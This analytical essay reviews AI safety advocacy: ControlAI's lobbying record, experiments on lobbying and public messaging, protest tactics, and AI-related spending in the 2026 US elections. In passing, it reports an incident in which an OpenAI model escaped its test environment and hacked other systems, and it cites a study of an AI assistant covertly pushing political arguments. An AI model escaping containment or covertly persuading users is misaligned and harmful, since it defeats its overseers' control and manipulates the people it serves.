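lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight British campaigns. They chose well-known and relatively successful ones that varied in method, size and subject, and collected figures on signatures, duration, staff and advantages at launch. They also rated how much each campaign asked of its supporters and how familiar its issue was. They concluded that ControlAI's pace was at or near the top, and that more funding for its outreach would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

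Only five of the eight are comparable, so the table leaves out the other three. Of those three, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited 1,152 local councillors, Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and the anti-poverty group Results UK counted membership of informal parliamentary groups. The table includes only members of the House of Commons (MPs), who have the final say on most laws. It uses the evaluators' figures, with annual rates calculated from them.

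| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament | What MPs agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | A motion for a climate law |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | A referendum on EU membership |
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | About 3 | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 | A climate and nature bill |
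| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informally | Open letters against net zero policies |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | Broad environmental principles |

By this measure ControlAI ranks in the middle. It recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour, which had fewer people working on Parliament but about 15 staff overall, mostly volunteers. The evaluators' more favourable result depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures, which brings ControlAI to about 94 signatories a year. They also put its reach at 8.9% of all parliamentarians. They seem to have divided all 125 signatories by about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone. The 93 signatories who sit in those houses make up about 6.6% of that membership.

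ControlAI deserves credit for starting with fewer advantages than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began. Experienced political insiders ran the People's Pledge, and 61% of the public already supported a referendum. ControlAI had no contacts and was campaigning on an unfamiliar subject. But AI became much more prominent during its campaign, and some signatories might have spoken out without a briefing.

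The evaluators are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft of the evaluation. The evaluators disclosed these ties and invited criticism, but did not name a funder. Their cost-effectiveness claim is weaker than the rest of the work because they compared staff numbers and did not estimate how much a signature reduces AI risk.

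A lawmaker's signature is valuable only if it leads them to do something harder later, as some signatories have done. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

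The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. In the UK, a bill from a backbench MP (one who holds no government post) rarely becomes law without the government's help, so 70 supporters from outside government have little power to pass it. But they can make the subject harder to avoid. On 19 November, Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Such a debate doesn't oblige ministers to act.

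ControlAI could measure its effect at almost no cost by choosing at random which lawmakers to contact first in each new country, since it plans to approach all of them eventually. If those contacted first then made more speeches about superintelligence or sponsored more amendments than those still waiting, the briefings would probably be the cause.

### What experiments and long-term studies found

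Political scientists have run such experiments on other subjects. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the people who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group mentioned this only to randomly selected offices. When it described them as donors, 12.5% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when it described them as constituents.

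This is strong evidence that money helps people get meetings, even though the result rests on only about a dozen such meetings. It may help to explain ControlAI's slower progress in Washington, where its staff request meetings with people who don't know them. But Kalla and Broockman measured access and did not show that donors changed anyone's vote.

Winning a legislator's support is harder than getting a meeting. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2024), by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments in two US state legislatures. Lobbyists approached randomly selected legislators about real bills, and the researchers compared those legislators' support with that of colleagues the lobbyists had not approached. They found no detectable effect on support in any of the four experiments.

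These results are a reason for caution about ControlAI's 48.5%, which has no comparison group. They don't prove that lobbying is useless, because experiments on small legislatures can miss real effects. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, with half of them lobbied and support near 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups. Combining four such experiments would reduce that to about 10 points. An effect of five points could go unnoticed, yet be enough to decide a close vote. Lobbying may also do more on a subject that lawmakers have never heard of than on one where they have already taken a side.

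The setting of a meeting may matter too. In *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022), lobbyists met some randomly chosen state legislators in their offices and others socially. Those who met a lobbyist socially were more likely to support the policy. Social lobbying favours groups with the time and money to build friendships, and industry has more of both.

Over longer periods, money has predicted lobbying results poorly. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) followed for four years a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying in Washington. Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues, and the side with more money, staff or members was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted. One reason is that most disputes have rich and poor groups on both sides, so their resources partly cancel out. Another is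 that existing policy already reflects the power of those who won earlier fights, and defending it is easier than changing it.

The usual inertia in policymaking hinders AI advocates who want major changes, such as a ban on superintelligence or a licensing system. It helps those who want to keep state laws, because federal preemption would also be a major change.

The imbalance of resources is large. lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings in the UK between late 2024 and the end of 2025 at which AI companies and their allies discussed the technology, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest that such a ratio poorly predicts who will win a particular dispute. Their sample included only issues that had already attracted lobbying, so the ratio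 may matter more for which proposals officials consider at all.

Lobbying can be worth its cost even if it only slightly changes the chance that a policy passes. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated that spending on lobbying barely changed the probability that Congress would enact an energy policy, but that the average return was above 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies. ControlAI reasons similarly when it estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing an international ban. However, it describes that probability as mostly gut feeling, whereas Kang had data on hundreds of policies.

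### Quiet advice or open demands

Advocates disagree about whether to help officials privately or to state publicly what they want. Those who prefer private advice argue that governments listen to people who solve their immediate problems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release. Founders Pledge points out that the agencies doing such tests are small and need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. An adviser who has spent years earning officials' trust can improve a test or the wording of a rule, but someone who publicly attacks a minister probably won't get the chance.

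People on this side also worry that a loud campaign will make AI safety a partisan cause. Some fear a worse outcome, in which politicians who become convinced of AI's power try to build it before a rival does. This fear is reasonable, because concern about AI helped to inspire the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic. ControlAI replies that governments behave differently from entrepreneurs, and that nobody gains power from a system that nobody can control. This reply is persuasive only if lawmakers are as ready to believe that nobody can control such a system as they are to believe that it would be powerful.

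ControlAI argues that advocates should state their demands openly because, in its experience, many lawmakers have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction from AI. It blames experts who soften their language, since a politician reasonably assumes that people who feared for everyone's lives would say so plainly. A specific public request also lets colleagues and voters see where each lawmaker stands. Advocates who try to protect their access to lawmakers by asking for a modest measure may get it and find that it does nothing to prevent superintelligence.

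Culpepper (2011) gives this side some academic support in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, a study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper found that business usually won while the public paid little attention, because officials then relied on its expertise and working groups. Business lost much of that advantage once voters cared. By this argument, safety groups that stay quiet are competing where companies are strongest. AI policy differs in that safety groups and government institutes have their own technical expertise.

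Groups that advise officials out of public view have also learned that trust inside government isn't enough, because a new government can ignore an adviser the public has never heard of. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, spent several years advising senior officials on AI and biosecurity. In 2026, Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 to build up polling, press work and shared messages with other groups, because political support for the UK's AI safety institutions had weakened.

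Whether private advice or public campaigning is more useful depends largely on what the government has already decided. If it intends to test models and needs to know how, a technical adviser can do more than a petition. If it has rejected a measure, as the British government has rejected a ban on superintelligence, private advice on how to draft one is of little use until public or parliamentary pressure grows. In many cases, both approaches can help. For example, Burnham has called the UK "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, so advisers can work privately on how to do that while campaigners hold him to his statement.

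Donors can fund both expertise and lobbying, but one organisation will struggle to do both well. Horizon would find it hard to place fellows with both Republicans and Democrats if it campaigned for a ban, and ControlAI would lose its main argument if it softened its message. The groups still need to know what the others are doing. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of safety organisations prepared separate responses, and some of their public messages contradicted one another. Founders Pledge has since given $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations. These groups can prevent duplicated work, but if they also press members to agree on one position, lawmakers may hear the same opinion many times and mistake it for independent advice.

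## Persuading the public

Public campaigns try to give lawmakers and companies a reason to act that private advice can't. They can raise support (the share of people who favour a policy) or salience (how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues). Support for regulating AI is already high but salience is low, so a campaign that only raises support will probably change little.

### How many people want regulation, and how many vote on it

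Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. On average, people in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, and their answers did not depend on whether they leaned left or right. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals with varying features. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, although in China the difference was too small to rule out chance. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if doing so slowed AI development.

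Far fewer people treat AI as a priority than think it likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. This means that roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Thinking extinction likely therefore seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats AI as a leading issue.

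Most voters in the November 2026 elections considered other issues more important than AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

The public can quickly come to care more about a danger once it becomes real. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much the issue would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If AI follows the same pattern, a campaign might achieve little for years and then matter a great deal after an accident, because people would already know which laws to demand.

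### Open letters

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused. The letter did bring the argument into newspapers and parliaments. Within a month, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law responded with their own letter, calling for a world summit on AI.

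CAIS took a different approach two months later, with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it together with leading academic researchers. The statement was meant to make the concern respectable, and it largely did. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September, and ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers relies on the same endorsements. But the lack of specific demands also meant that the companies could sign and carry on as before.

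The October 2025 statement on superintelligence again made a firm demand, this time for a prohibition. It gathered more than 130,000 signatures from across the political spectrum, including those of the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. That range of support may have made it easier for British MPs to back a ban in 2026. No government has adopted the ban.

There is less evidence that letters moved the general public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Letters also rely on their signers' authority, which may be a weak way to persuade strangers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested separate arguments for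 AI risk and found that the appeal to expert opinion did the least to raise people's estimates of the danger. Letters probably work better on journalists and officials, who need to know whether a worry is respectable before they spend time on it.

### Books, videos and advertising

Books and videos can explain an argument at length, and sometimes only a few people in their audience matter most. Elon Musk publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the following year. The book may not have caused that decision, but the example is consistent with the fear that warnings about AI can inspire people to build it.

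Videos are easier to measure because platforms record how long people watch. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this formula for comparing them:

value per dollar = views × length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total viewer-minutes. The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills. The fidelity weight measures how well a minute of the video conveys its point, relative to a minute of video by Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos. The message weight ranges from −1, for the opposite of what the donor wants people to hear, to 1, for an exact match.

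Miles's own channel is a simple example because its fidelity weight is 1 by definition and its message weight was also 1. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that it got 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, and they gave its audience a weight of 12. That works out to 31.6 million × 12 ÷ $1 million, or about 380 weighted minutes per dollar. They estimated 150 to 300 for good channels in general.

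Miles then gave his own figures in the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a forum copy of the analysis. He said that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, that people had watched his channel for longer than estimated, and that most of his viewers had seen him on another channel, Computerphile. The table shows how much his figures change the result.

| Assumptions | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Audience weight | Weighted minutes per dollar |
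|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 380 |
| Original estimate, with the audience weight given to another channel, Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 130 |
| Miles's figures for his own channel | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 12 | 1,900 |
| Miles's figures, including Computerphile | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,700 |

Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which is fair to count. But the highest result is about 45 times the lowest, so the measure can't reliably rank two channels unless their results differ greatly. The audience weight is the least certain input. Abramovitch based the weight of 12 partly on asking roughly 50 people, mostly visitors to two San Francisco gatherings, who they watched. All of them mentioned Miles first.

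A deeper objection is that viewer-minutes don't measure whether people act on what they watch. One commenter compared using them to counting the bednets a malaria charity hands out instead of the cases it prevents. Michaël Trazzi, a video maker whose own channels had scored badly, gave an example in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video solely to persuade viewers to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. A more polished video by Rational Animations, made with ControlAI, had 1.4 million views and produced far fewer emails. At the smaller channel's rate, it would have produced 35,000.

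Trazzi therefore proposed multiplying views by the share that lead to an action. This is a better measure for a campaign that wants emails, though an email is only a step towards changing a vote. It would undervalue videos that influence people slowly. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and that kind of change may take years of watching. Donors could ask organisations such as MATS to record which videos their applicants had seen and when, which would cost almost nothing.

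80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has the most impressive audience figures. Its 2025 video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control, cost about $160,000 including staff time. Viewers watched it for 1.4 million hours, or 525 minutes per dollar before any weighting. But the nonprofit had no good data on whether the video changed anyone's behaviour, and thought an hour of watching might be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website.

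Paid advertising reaches people who would never choose to watch a video about AI risk. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that promoting a video on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same, before production costs. Successful videos cost much less per viewer-minute, but funders can't guarantee that a video will succeed. The best evidence that issue advertising can work comes from climate change. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Goldberg, Gustafson, Rosenthal and Leiserowitz tested a month of online video advertisements in two US congressional districts. The campaign raised Republicans' acceptance of basic facts about climate change by several percentage points. AI campaigners could run the same kind of trial by advertising in randomly chosen districts and polling people both there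 and in districts without the advertisements.

### What message experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the US and UK, that tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, as critics claim. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants still rated as more likely than catastrophe.

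One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this. So the public can worry about both catastrophe and present harms. The experiments did not study newspapers or legislatures, which have limited space and time.

Longer texts can also shift opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" condition in which 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, though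 some of that shift may be because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading. The results were inconclusive on whether readers became more convinced that humans could lose control of AI, the danger that most concerns safety campaigners.

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 appeared to do more. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. But people chose from seven ranges, so the median moved by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys did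 not change their answer.

These 89 people were about half of an audience that had chosen to attend a talk on this subject. Beforehand, 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably easier to convince than people who would avoid it. The 89 also gave their answers immediately after the talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The most useful finding for campaigners is that the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs slightly.

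The subject of a message may matter more than how well it is explained. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans several sets of four messages and asked which message in each set would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to care about dangers outside their own experience. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, but the researchers argue that its viewers already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

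This test ranked messages against one another but didn't record whether anyone acted. Some of the researchers also work for groups that campaign on AI, although their finding is awkward for campaigners who talk mainly about extinction. A movement built on fears about jobs may win laws about jobs, such as retraining schemes, that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Describing a real incident may make catastrophic risk seem more plausible to the public. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members used dials to record their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced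 the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophic risk much more plausible, though Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, which may explain some of the difference. In the first round, participants supported specific measures such as a "kill switch" whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince people of catastrophic risk before asking for a law.

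### How long persuasion lasts

Most of these studies measured opinions within minutes of trying to change them, so they probably overstate what a campaign achieves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation meant to change their minds on various issues. The effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable, and the effect of talking to an AI had shrunk to 14% of its original size.

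People also pay closer attention in an experiment than in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared a single open conversation about a universal basic income with eight weeks in which an AI assistant covertly made arguments about it during everyday use. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would shift 21% of votes on the proposal, while the eight weeks would shift about 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero.

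The Existential Risk Observatory is a nonprofit that places articles about AI in newspapers and magazines. Its founder reported in a forum comment that 22% of people changed their minds about the risk after exposure to its work, and multiplied such rates by audience figures to estimate that it had changed 1.8 million minds. The audience figures rest mostly on circulation, which the founder accepts may be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never read the article, and those who do may read it less carefully than survey participants. A follow-up survey after at least three months, with a comparison group that saw nothing, would give donors better evidence.

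### Protest and the radical flank

Protesters try to attract news coverage and show that some people care enough to give up their time. AI protests have been small so far. About 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office in the summer of 2025 to complain that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing safety information. PauseAI, which organised the protest, then persuaded 60 British politicians to sign a letter making the same complaint. The protest may have helped, but PauseAI might have got the signatures anyway. That September, Trazzi and others went on hunger strike outside DeepMind and Anthropic. They got news coverage, but neither company agreed to their demands.

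Disruptive protest might still help moderate groups through the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes moderates look more acceptable. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg report two experiments on animal rights and climate activism with 2,772 people. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about one that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. A group that calls for a complete ban on superintelligence but avoids radical tactics may therefore do little to make safety testing look moderate.

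Evidence from a real campaign is weaker but points the same way. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A UN climate summit took place at the same time, so the protest may not explain the whole increase. Donors can respond similarly. In a 1984 study of the US civil rights movement, Haines found that outside funding for moderate organisations grew as radical ones became more prominent.

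Other research shows that protest can backfire. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that people supported a movement less after reading that its members had blocked traffic or damaged property, because they identified less with the protesters. Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

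These findings are compatible if people can tell moderate groups from radical ones. Friends of the Earth was already well known when Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway. Few people could explain the difference between PauseAI, which holds lawful protests, and Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, so anger at one could easily spread to the other. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, which said it remained committed to nonviolence. An actual attack would probably harm every AI safety group far more than a radical flank could help. A donor who funds protest should therefore pay for training in nonviolence, and for surveys of public opinion about both the protesters and moderate groups before and after each large action.

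## Spending money on elections

Donors who can't persuade lawmakers can try to replace them. In the 2026 US elections, two rival networks of political committees spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. The industry network wanted to keep AI regulation light, and the other wanted to strengthen it. The candidate AI safety donors most wanted to elect lost in June, and the industry network lost its most expensive contested race in November.

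AI safety donors had tried this before. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran in a Democratic primary (the vote that chooses a party's candidate) for a House seat in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried funded to promote pandemic prevention, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Few people in the district knew Flynn, and the outside money became an issue in the campaign. Even with this spending, he lost by about 37% to 18%, though he might have done even worse without it.

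### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and has received more than $140 million. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Its largest donors include the Brockmans and the founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Stan reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily against a few critics in 2024 and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future's arms include Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones.

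Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. They want frontier developers to disclose more about their models, and they oppose preemption of state laws. Their network consists of the nonprofit Public First Action and three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. By the end of June 2026, the network had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending.

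Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, half in February 2026 and half in July. Neither gift may pay for efforts to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the second. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the limit on the first gift only in April, after Transformer asked about the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Until then, newspapers had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer thought this mistake had probably helped Public First, because politicians believed a very rich company would defend them.

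The limit still leaves Public First Action considerable freedom. It can praise a politician as long as it doesn't tell people how to vote, and it ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". Anthropic's money can also allow the group to spend more of other donors' money on elections. Lawyers usually take the limit on an advocacy nonprofit's election work to mean less than half of its spending, so if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

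Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees gave more than $2.2 million directly to the super PACs, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The company has a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give to candidates in both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

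Some critics see little difference between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a very small group of companies, executives and investors is drowning out ordinary voters, and that each has a financial interest in the rules it is trying to shape. The watchdog group wants stronger disclosure laws and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending. Public First's supporters can reply that its policies poll well and that it would be foolish to let Leading the Future spend unopposed. That justifies opposing Leading the Future, but Anthropic still has an interest in the outcome.

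### What the published totals count

Published totals for AI money in these elections range from about $21 million to more than $180 million because they cover different committees, races and dates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) provides the most useful breakdown, using federal election records to follow the two networks until late October.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
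| $21.3 million | The race of one New York candidate, Alex Bores: $8.16 million from Leading the Future against him and $13.16 million from Public First for him | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | Spending by both sides in the same primary, probably including other groups | InternetUA |
| $50.7 million | All congressional primaries: $27.4 million from Leading the Future and $23.3 million from Public First | Sledge |
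| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and investor in Anthropic, accounts for part of the gap between the first two totals. He separately pledged $3.5 million to support Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). That brings the total to $24.8 million, so other groups presumably spent the remaining $4 million or so. Stan puts Public First's own spending on Bores at about $15 million, nearly $2 million above Sledge's figure, possibly because Stan counted an allied committee.

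By 26 October the two networks had also spent $8.5 million on the general election, bringing their combined total to about $59 million. The $79 million figure also includes the final week and probably some smaller committees. The largest total counts donations, and much of that money never reached a congressional race. Some came from Anthropic, whose gifts can't fund election campaigns, and Leading the Future ended the year with just over $20 million unspent.

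### The estimate for Alex Bores

Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, made the most detailed public estimate of what a campaign donation could achieve. It concerns Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier developers. On 20 October 2025, Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would decide who held it. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated the cost of raising that chance by one percentage point.

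1. **Close defeats.** Neyman expected about 35% of the vote for the favourite, Micah Lasher, and 25% for Bores, with a wide range of possible results around those figures. The model gave Bores a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. **The price of a vote.** Neyman assumed that $300 of advertising would win one vote. An extra 1,000 votes would then cost $300,000 and add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of winning, which is $187,500 per point.
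3. **Early money.** A large first-day total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals, so Neyman counted money given that day 2.5 times. This cut the price to $75,000.
4. **The opponents' reaction.** Neyman took off 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke more spending against him. This raised the price to about $83,000, which Neyman rounded to $85,000.

Neyman then estimated how much a victory would reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future. The first factor was the 5-point difference Neyman thought it would make to that risk if the US government handled AI wisely instead of unwisely. The second was Congress's share of the government's influence, which Neyman put at 10%. Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI, and might do as much good again in other roles, such as a cabinet post, so Neyman doubled the result:

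5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

On these figures, an $85,000 gift would raise the chance of victory by one percentage point and so reduce existential risk by 1 in 500,000. That December, Neyman judged gifts to Bores to be about 25 times as good as gifts to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, he judged them to be about 10 times as good.

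### Testing the numbers

The chance of a close defeat is the best supported of these numbers. Lasher won by about 39% to 35%. If 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had expected, the margin was about 3,600 votes. That is close enough to make the model reasonable, but a single result can't show whether the true chance was 1% or 3%.

The cost of winning a vote is much less certain. Neyman started from a rule of thumb of $100 per vote, tripled it because New York is expensive, and admitted having no good source for it. By April 2026, when outside groups were spending far more than expected, Neyman thought $3,500 would win about five votes, or about $700 per vote.

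The multiplier for early money came from political operatives, who typically said that early donations were worth two to four times as much as later ones. Operatives have a reason to hurry donors, so Neyman chose 2.5, near the bottom of the range. Bores became a leading contender, but the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and most of the local Democratic establishment backed Lasher. If early money helps mainly by winning over such people, 2.5 looks too high.

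Neyman also underestimated the opposition. In making the 10% deduction, Neyman assumed that a strong first day might draw in a super PAC that would spend about $2 million, but Leading the Future spent four times that. Neyman also left friendly super PACs out of the calculation. Public First's $13 million of support probably reduced the value of small donations more than the attacks did, since a campaign gains less from another advertisement when voters have already seen hundreds.

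No data support the four factors in the second calculation. A person who thinks that catastrophe is unlikely, or that governments can do little to prevent it, would use a number far smaller than 5%. The 10% for Congress is also a guess, and the 2% for Bores is more than ten times an equal share for one of its 535 members. Neyman argues that Bores might have been the only member who both understood AI safety and made it a priority. Neyman also put the combined chance of Bores becoming a senator, cabinet official, governor or president at about 10%, so to justify the doubling, such a post would have to do roughly ten times as much good as the House seat. Halving all four factors would reduce the result to 1 in 80,000.

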